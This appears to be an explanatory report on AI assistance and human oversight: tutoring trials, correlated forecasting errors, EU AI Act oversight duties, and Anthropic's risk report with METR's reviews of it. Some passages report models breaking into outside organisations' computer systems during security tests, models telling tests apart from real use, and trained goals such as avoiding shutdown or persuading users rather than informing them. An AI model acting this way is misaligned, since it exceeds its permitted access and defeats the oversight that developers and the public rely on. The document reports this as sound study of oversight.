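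In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at a large US university. When they compared sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities (0.90 standard deviations less), so the tutor may have replaced work that taught them more.

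The obvious difference is that teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the AI, while the university students received access to a tool. The trials also differed in age group, subject, country and measure of success. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company designed and scored the tests. The interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, which is a concern if the aim is to help weaker trainees improve.

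Other trials support the idea that design matters, but they don't support a simple rule about which design is best. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI improved learning among 7,200 university students when their own instructors designed how to use it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging signs of lasting learning when AI help was part of a system that required students to master each exercise, but the gains were only marginally significant.

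Making people work alone before they use AI may not help them learn more. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read alone first. An organisation that trains risk analysts with AI would therefore do well to test its own programme by comparing how trainees perform without AI at the end.

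### Which skills can people safely give up?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but this has not made bridges worse. If AI reliably does a task better and more cheaply, people could spend their practice time on something more useful.

The two main reasons to keep a skill that a machine has taken over are to be able to do the work if the machine fails and to check the machine's output. Neither reason applies to every skill. Bainbridge pointed out that where shutting down a process is simple and cheap, a machine can do it automatically, so nobody needs the skill of rescuing the process by hand. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down this way.

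Checking work requires only some of the skills needed to do it. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less for programmers as AI writes more code. It considers finding errors, reading code, and understanding the principles behind it the most important abilities for overseeing AI. In the earlier hospital example, an engineer reviewing an AI's fault tree needs to ask whether both generators draw on the same fuel tank and notice when a result is ten times too low, but doesn't need to multiply the failure probabilities by hand.

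People may learn to check work by doing the work they would like to give up. In the Trio experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that fixing these errors taught them to find others. An engineer who has never drawn a fault tree may likewise not know where to look for shared causes. Bainbridge similarly argued that people neither understand classroom teaching well nor remember it unless they also practise.

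Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. The most reliable systems may need the most training of this kind, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

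Risk analysts could do the same with a sample of their cases. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours by hand and two with AI. A team that does one analysis in ten by hand averages 2.8 hours per analysis and keeps 90 per cent of the time that AI saves. Comparing the unaided analyses from year to year would also show whether the team's skill was declining, which AI-assisted work could hide.

### Why averaging needs different mistakes

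Even if every analyst stays competent, a group can gain less from averaging its members' estimates when they all consult the same AI. Averaging cancels out part of their errors, but not the errors they all share.

Suppose that several analysts estimate how much power a storm will cut off. Each is typically wrong by 200 megawatts, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low. If the correlation between any two analysts' errors is *ρ*, the typical error of the average of *n* estimates is

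200 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

| Estimates averaged | Typical error if *ρ* = 0 | If *ρ* = 0.2 | If *ρ* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW |
| 3 | 115 MW | 137 MW | 184 MW |
| 10 | 63 MW | 106 MW | 178 MW |
| 100 | 20 MW | 91 MW | 176 MW |

Three analysts with independent errors do better than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.77. But the hundred would look more trustworthy, because their estimates would be close together.

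### Do AI models share their mistakes?

The figure of 0.77 is the average correlation between two models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, in which Theodor Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions to three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation. By the formula above, averaging the three models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise this number above 1.3.

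The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. That comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are, because an error here is the gap between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Some of that gap is due to chance, which is the same for everyone forecasting the event. If two forecasters each pick at random between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of heads for every coin toss, they share no mistaken belief, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96 because they face the same tosses.

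All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. An analyst who checked one model's forecast against another's would often have seen two similar forecasts that were both too high.

These models are older and answered from a short prompt without searching the news. Today's forecasting bots do far better, and some combine several models. Their errors may be less alike than those of the older models, or more alike if the bots all use the same articles and market prices.

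### Does the bias pass to people?

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But they also moved towards the correct answer, as forecasts should when news comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models (p = 0.36).

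The test was too weak to rule out an influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have detected it only about 23 per cent of the time. The later forecasts could also date from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for little more than two months. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to a model, since their combined forecasts had about half the Brier score (lower is better) of the best of the three models. By summer 2026, when bots had roughly caught up with professionals, copying an AI would have been much more tempting.

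*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing and could now reinforce them, by confirming people's mistakes where a colleague might disagree. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated it by 25 percentage points. With so few topics, and only 16 technology questions from that period, this is still a hypothesis. The resemblance also seemed to disappear after the launch, although that change could easily be due to chance.

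An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues provides more direct evidence. A deliberately overconfident assistant made group forecasts less accurate overall on five of the six questions. Its users can't have acquired that bias elsewhere, but a result from one bad assistant does not show how often ordinary models have this effect.

### Do people's analyses become more alike?

People could also start to think more alike without becoming less accurate. *Generative AI and Creativity*, the review that found small gains in creative output, also found that people's ideas became less varied when they worked with AI. This matters for hazard identification, where a team needs many different ideas and a single unusual one may be the most valuable. If ten engineers each ask the same model for hazards, each may list more than they would without it, while the team as a whole finds fewer.

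Evidence from forecasting is thinner. Spiro found no change after ChatGPT's launch in how much the combined forecasts varied from one question to another. Individual forecasters could still have become more alike in their answers to each question, but researchers would need to compare the separate forecasts behind each combined one to detect that.

A team can measure this by having members write down their estimates before and after they consult an AI. If the estimates move closer together but no closer to the outcomes, the AI has made the team more confident without making it more accurate. For hazards with no outcomes to check against, the team can at least count how many different ideas it had before and after.

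*The Oracle's Fingerprint* draws a parallel with banking, citing a 2011 paper by Haldane and May on risk in that sector. When banks rely on the same risk models, their investments can look safely diversified until they all fail together.

Suppose ten banks each use a risk model that has a 2 per cent chance per year of badly underestimating losses. If the banks use separate models that fail independently, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If the banks share one model, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it fails for all ten. The banks may then all try to sell the same investments at once, which lowers prices and increases everyone's losses.

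The average number of banks caught out is the same in both cases, one every five years. A bank that looked only at its own record would see no reason to avoid the shared model, and might well choose it because it was cheaper or slightly more accurate. The same is true of power companies that all use one AI to check their relay settings. To see the risk, a regulator would need to ask not only how accurate each company's AI is, but also how many other companies use it.

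## Does requiring human oversight keep decisions safe?

A regulator could also require every power company to have a person check its AI's recommendations. Many laws and policies already contain such a rule. How well it works depends on whether the person has enough time, information and power to stop a bad decision, and few of these rules require evidence that they do.

### What European law asks of the overseer

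The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of electricity supply. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must build in safeguards, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or both. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives one difficulty with each.

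| What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | People who rarely do the work themselves may not recognise an anomaly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Fluent explanations and irrelevant citations can mislead |
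| Disregard, override or reverse the output | People also override right answers |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Some systems, such as a power grid in a crisis, may have no safe state to halt in |

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for AI that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker spots 60 per cent of false matches and they err independently, together they spot 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, because both are looking at the same blurred face, they spot 72 per cent. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can deprive people of their liberty.

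None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for adequate oversight.

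Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine why the Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias, a choice the legislative history does not explain. They also argue that the law puts the duty in the wrong place. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but many of its causes, such as workload, arise in the organisation that uses the system. It is also much easier for a regulator to check that a manual contains a warning than to check whether the warning changes what anyone does.

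The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an AI's advice even when it is right. Yet the physicians who used the dermatology AI CORA got more answers wrong by rejecting its correct advice than by accepting its incorrect advice. A warning against relying too much on AI could lead people to reject correct advice more often.

### Green's objection

"Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, had made the fullest case for Walter's view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies.

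Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can judge an algorithm's advice, catch its mistakes and correct its biases, but experiments mostly show that they cannot do this reliably. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed algorithms. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm to decide who gets bail or benefits can answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The public then feels safer than it is, and neither the agency nor the company that sold the algorithm has to show that the algorithm works.

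Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public, or its representatives, would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

The first part of the argument needs qualifying, because people working with AI have sometimes outperformed it, as in the spinal X-ray study. But results vary so much between tasks that an agency cannot assume its own officials will succeed, which supports Green's remedy. The second part depends on what agencies would do without the rule. If they would drop their flawed algorithms, requiring human oversight does harm by keeping those algorithms in use. If they would run the same algorithms unchecked, even a poor check may be better than none. Green shows that the policies give agencies an excuse to use flawed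 algorithms, but not how often agencies would have held back without it.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a further harm, to the overseer. She argues that when a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

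One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident, which many people put down to operator error. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but other people's design decisions had made those mistakes likely.

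If Elish is right, a badly designed oversight rule also weakens the incentive to improve the system. A power company that can blame an operator for approving a faulty relay setting has less reason to ask why its AI proposed the setting, or why the operator had only one minute to look at it.

### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human oversight reply that critics are wrong to judge it by average accuracy. They give three reasons why an overseer may be worth having even if accuracy falls.

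People may catch rare but very large errors. Suppose an AI processes 10,000 benefit claims and gets 300 wrong. It overcharges 299 people by €100 each and wrongly demands €200,000 from one other. An official who corrects only the €200,000 error, and wrongly charges €100 on 50 claims the AI got right, lowers accuracy from 97 to 96.5 per cent. But the total wrongly charged falls from €229,900 to €34,900.

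Requiring human oversight works when gross errors are easy to spot. The physicians who used CORA usually resisted its wrong advice, but not when a citation seemed to support it. A demand for €200,000 stands out, but if an AI classifies a catastrophic accident sequence as harmless, it gives the same one-word verdict as for a thousand sequences that really are harmless.

A person can also answer for a decision. An official can explain it to the people affected, give evidence to an inquiry and lose their job over it. A language model can write an explanation but cannot bear the consequences. Elish's argument limits this case for human oversight, because it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could have changed.

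Finally, people can question the goal an AI is given. For example, an AI that chooses which districts lose power in a shortage might aim to cut off as few customers as possible. It might then always choose the same thinly populated valley, which would be correct by that measure. An operator who knows that people there rely on electric medical equipment can object to the measure itself.

However, neither accountability nor debate about aims requires a person to approve every output. A named director can answer for the whole system, and residents of the valley can challenge its aim at a public hearing before the company switches it on. Both resemble Green's proposal more than they resemble an operator clicking "approve". Catching errors is still the strongest reason to check individual cases, and organisations can measure how well the checks do this.

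### Thirty alerts an hour

An effective overseer needs time to check, information that reveals errors, the skill to recognise them, enough independence to disagree, and the authority to act. Independence means having evidence other than the AI's own account and facing no penalty for disagreeing. In addition to Article 14's requirements, the AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case.

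Consider a grid control room where an AI recommends 30 actions an hour, such as connecting a reactor or changing a relay setting. An operator needs four minutes to check one properly and has 30 minutes an hour left after other duties. The share the operator can check is

minutes available / (alerts per hour × minutes per alert) = 30 / (30 × 4) = 25 per cent

The table follows 100 dangerously wrong recommendations through the five conditions. Its percentages are invented, and each applies to the errors left from the row above.

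| Condition | What goes wrong | Errors left, one operator | Errors left, four operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One operator cannot open 75% of the alerts | 25 | 100 |
| Information | In 20%, readings from small solar plants are missing | 20 | 80 |
| Skill | In 25%, the operator does not recognise the error | 15 | 60 |
| Independence | In 20%, the operator has doubts but defers to the AI | 12 | 48 |
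| Authority | In 25%, a supervisor's permission to override comes too late | **9 stopped** | **36 stopped** |

With one operator on duty, 91 of the 100 errors get through, though the company could truthfully say that a person oversees every recommendation. Better training, data and procedures could raise the number stopped to 25 at most, because the operator doesn't open the other 75 alerts. Quadrupling the staff would raise it to only 36, because the combined weaknesses in training, data and procedures would still let the other 64 through.

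The company could have the AI rank its recommendations by risk so that the operator checks the riskiest quarter. If that quarter contained 80 of the 100 errors, the operator would stop about 29 errors, nearly as many as four operators would without a ranking. But the AI is likely to rank a dangerous action low because it wrongly judged the action safe when recommending it. A separate system that ranked the actions using different data would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

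Some decisions happen too fast for any operator to review. The Iberian cascade took about 24 seconds, a tenth of the time needed to check one alert. People can oversee a process that fast only in advance, by testing the automatic response and setting its limits.

A regulator could ask for these figures instead of asking whether a human is in the loop. It could also require the company to plant faulty recommendations in simulator sessions and count how many its operators stop while working at their normal pace. This would supply the evidence that Green wants, at least for the kinds of fault planted.

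### When people can only oversee the overseer

Large AI developers already have far more material than people can read. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests that were mistakenly given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more cases. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

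Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. People can realistically oversee only the scanner, by testing how much it misses. The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scanner that caught only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so finding them was an easier test than finding something new.

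### Experts review an AI company's safety case

Oversight may fail simply because the overseers lack skill, so it is useful to look at a case where they were experts. In October 2026, three staff members at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) that covers misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of misalignment leading to a catastrophe was low. It based this conclusion on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

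Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

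A calculation with made-up numbers shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, the model is capable of causing one, and the safeguards fail.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| A more capable model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 100 |

The risk from today's model can be low even when the evidence about misalignment and safeguards is poor, because the model's capabilities are limited. The same evidence would be dangerously inadequate for a more capable model. An assurance based on limited capabilities therefore stops being valid as models improve, which in this field happens within months.

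Testing may not give much warning, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic lists a version of this problem as a limitation of its own analysis.

The reviewers clearly had the skill, but the other conditions were weaker. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. They had no authority over whether Anthropic used its models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

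A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no power that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify such a reviewer. The October review weakens the charge that METR cannot be critical, since METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but it does not answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's power. METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict in May on part of Anthropic's previous risk report, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence inadequate to show it.

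Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It shared extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but other experts cannot check whether the conclusions follow, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

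These reviews still gave outsiders useful information, a benefit that a measure of accuracy would not capture. METR did not overturn Anthropic's verdict, but it told the public how little that verdict depended on safeguards. Governments and customers can use that information when they decide whether to trust the same argument about the next model.

### Keeping a human in military decisions

Governments have begun to make similar promises about weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree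 on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and did not define "major". The word "involved" could describe either a general who plans an attack over several days with an AI's help or an officer who has ten minutes to approve a list of 200 targets, which is three seconds for each.

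Two Cold War incidents show that human oversight can correct a system's error or introduce a new one, depending partly on the evidence and time people have. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm because he knew the system was new, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and had no independent confirmation from ground radar. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting gunboats and had only minutes to decide, reported under stress that it was descending towards them.

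## Would better AI analysis tools reduce large-scale risks?

The crew of the *Vincennes* misjudged the situation even though the ship's computer system had the correct information, so better information does not automatically lead to better decisions. Some researchers nevertheless think AI tools for forecasting, analysis and negotiation could lower even the risk of human extinction. They want people to build these tools as early as possible instead of waiting for the market to supply them.

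### The case for building them early

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and the paper regards rapid AI progress as the greatest source of them today. The argument has three steps:

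1. Some AI tools would lower these risks. Forecasting tools could reveal a danger early, negotiation tools could help rivals agree on a response, and other tools could speed up the response itself, such as screening for dangerous viruses.
2. People can make these tools arrive sooner. They can collect training data, build software around existing models, persuade AI companies to give the tools computing power, and remove obstacles to adoption such as poor interfaces.
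3. While AI is improving quickly, a small change in timing can matter, because a protective tool might then arrive before the danger it protects against.

Suppose a new weapon creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until a complete defence is in use. The table shows the effect of finishing the defence four months sooner.

| When the defence would have arrived | Risk without the speed-up | Risk with it |
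|---|---|---|
| 36 months after the weapon | 52% | 48% |
| 3 months after | 6% | 0% |
| 3 months before | 0% | 0% |

Developing a defence sooner helps even if the weapon still comes first, because it shortens the period of danger. It achieves nothing if the defence would have come first anyway. A forecasting tool protects people only if someone acts on the forecast.

Forethought prefers speeding up protective tools to slowing down dangerous ones because a single group can build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas a delay often needs wide agreement. It suggests that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up protective tools.

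Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that better analysis might matter so much because most of the risk of an AI takeover, and most of the risk of extinction, comes from "unforced errors". Nearly all powerful people want to avoid these outcomes, but many underestimate the danger of a takeover. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about that danger, Finnveden's estimate of its probability would fall by more than half.

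This is a personal judgement about a world in which people hold accurate beliefs. Merely having tools that could supply those beliefs might reduce the risk by less. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent and accurate beliefs would halve it, tools that took people a fifth of the way to such beliefs might lower it only to 9 per cent.

Finnveden also suspects that the world would be safer if AI became good at understanding events before it became good at inventing technology. That may not happen by itself. Developers can quickly see whether a new program runs, which gives them plenty of feedback for training an AI, but a policy forecast may take years to score.

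### From proposals to products

Forecasting assistants are already on sale. The blogger Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. It estimated a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival product's estimate was 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 per cent. Agreement on one question does not show that any of these estimates is right. The price is still important, because hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few organisations consult them about everyday decisions.

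Tools for checking claims are less mature. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes adding context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. The social network X has a limited version of this. Since 2025 it has let AI programs draft notes on posts, and it displays the notes that human raters with differing views find helpful. Fact tracing would follow a claim back to its source and map the evidence and reasoning behind it. In a dam review, it could show that three reports giving the same safe water level had all copied the figure from the original drawings. Argument maps, which set out the reasons for and against a claim as a tree, are older than today's language models, and the website Kialo has hosted them since 2017.

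Forethought imagines an AI that helps negotiators by comparing many possible agreements, or by reading both sides' confidential information without revealing it to either. Google DeepMind researchers published tests of a simpler mediator in 2024. It read people's opinions on a political question and drafted a statement the group might share. Participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake, while rival governments have reasons to hide what they would accept.

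Charities fund some of this work. Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 on pilot projects. Several of the projects are continuing, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes another programme, whose projects include a news monitor that sets opposing views side by side.

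### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI, wants to change how the underlying AI learns. Today's models first learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as pleasing the user or avoiding shutdown. A model with such goals might distort its analysis to achieve them.

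Their alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would work in three stages:

1. Software labels the training text to keep claims separate from facts. A press release that calls a dam safe becomes "the dam's owner said in 2019 that the dam was safe".
2. A model learns to give the probabilities that this evidence supports. Its developers never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer, so its training gives it no reason to try to influence events.
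3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same model to estimate whether the answer would cause harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, so even an honest answer can do harm. Suppose a bank has a 1 per cent chance of collapse if the system publishes no forecast, but a 3 per cent chance if it publishes one that frightens depositors. If the guardrail lets the odds of harm no more than double, it withholds the forecast, because publishing would roughly triple them (from 0.01/0.99 to 0.03/0.97). But if the system withheld forecasts only for shaky banks, depositors might learn to treat a missing forecast as a warning.

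The safety argument is that a serious deception would require many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise together by accident. If it needed 20 false answers, and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 20 arising together would be one in 10²⁰. Bengio and colleagues prove more generally that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce and that training does not favour them. They argue for both assumptions, but both still need experimental testing.

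The proof does not cover honest mistakes. If the training data contained nothing about grids collapsing through excess voltage, 20 answers could all underestimate that danger for the same reason. The proof also does not cover people who misuse honest answers or the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two planned uses: blocking harmful actions by other AI systems and helping scientists form hypotheses. The paper sets requirements for the labelling software but does not supply a finished method. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 with $40 million in donations. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. By then, organisations may rely heavily on ordinary models for their analysis.

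### Would the tools arrive anyway?

If analysis tools are valuable, companies have a reason to build them without encouragement. Forethought accepts that nobody is likely to make a tool available decades sooner, and that the most profitable ones may arrive only weeks sooner. But its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a short lead can matter at a critical moment and that funders can choose tools the market neglects.

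The objection now looks strong for forecasting. Several start-ups sell or trade on AI forecasts, and the chance of trading profits gives them a strong incentive to improve those forecasts. Software for verifying arms treaties has far fewer customers, so extra money would probably make more difference there.

Better AI could also make today's tools obsolete. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, model quality was the main obstacle two years earlier, but many useful tools now need only development work. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forethought therefore recommends starting now on work that takes human time, such as collecting expert judgements of what wise decisions look like. This answer to the problem of obsolescence is persuasive, but it supports a narrower programme than building every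 useful tool as early as possible.

Work on these tools may also speed up AI progress in general, leaving less time to prepare for its dangers. Forethought expects negotiation tools to have little effect of this kind, because they contribute little to AI research. Automated safety research could have a larger effect, because methods for automating one kind of research may help to automate another. Developing it early is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the lost preparation time.

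### Who else gets the tools?

An AI that helps an engineer find the weak point in a power grid can also help a saboteur find it. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends partly on how much of the risk comes from mistakes rather than deliberate attacks. Suppose it cuts the risk from mistakes by 25 per cent and raises the risk from attacks by 50 per cent. If mistakes account for 80 per cent of the total risk, the total falls by 10 per cent. If they account for half, the total rises by 12.5 per cent. The two effects cancel out when mistakes make up two-thirds of the risk.

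Finnveden's view that most extinction risk comes from unforced errors does not settle which side of that threshold the world is on, because "most" could mean any share over half. The share must also differ between risks, and is probably high for dam failures and low for engineered pandemics. Funders could therefore favour tools that mainly help defenders, such as systems that screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

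The tools could also give a few owners an advantage. Forethought warns that a small group could use coordination tools to gain and keep power, and that an organisation with the best analysis could use its profits or political success to stay ahead. One start-up founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had started to compete. Such competition limits an advantage only where rivals have comparable tools. Finnveden argues that if the tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need access to them at about the same time to check one another.

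### Tools that persuade instead of inform

Developers can train a forecasting tool against what happened, but they have no such standard for a tool that clarifies a moral question or drafts a national strategy. If they reward it for answers that people find helpful, it may learn to satisfy people instead of informing them. The physicians who followed wrong advice because a citation seemed to support it show how easily users could fail to notice.

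A misleading tool could also be hard to replace. Forethought describes a cycle in which people adopt a tool they trust, and its popularity leads others to trust it. A mediocre early product could keep its lead by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals.

Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools work, and Finnveden suggests several tests for them. Evaluators could check whether an AI gives contradictory answers to different audiences, or whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with it. The second test can detect an AI that misleads people without stating anything false, but evaluators need to know the right answers to use it.

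This weakens the reply about neglected tools. Companies invest most readily where results are easy to score, so the areas they neglect are often those where a bad tool is hardest to detect. Speeding up the development of tools for those areas would be risky unless there were already ways to test them.

### Do institutions act on better forecasts?

Pérez-Ortiz describes an encouraging case from the Australian state of Victoria, where a system monitored the symptoms that hospitals reported. Within four months, it helped officials identify and deal with six public health problems, though this does not show how many they would have found without it. Pérez-Ortiz also cites a 2024 report that 37 per cent of UK government departments were actively using AI. This figure does not show whether AI forecasts changed any decisions, since a department might use AI only for tasks such as drafting letters.

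Texas is a discouraging case because the plant owners who had not adopted the recommended winter protection already had a warning and a remedy, so a better forecast alone might not have changed much. *AI for Epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be to get more people to try to understand things accurately.

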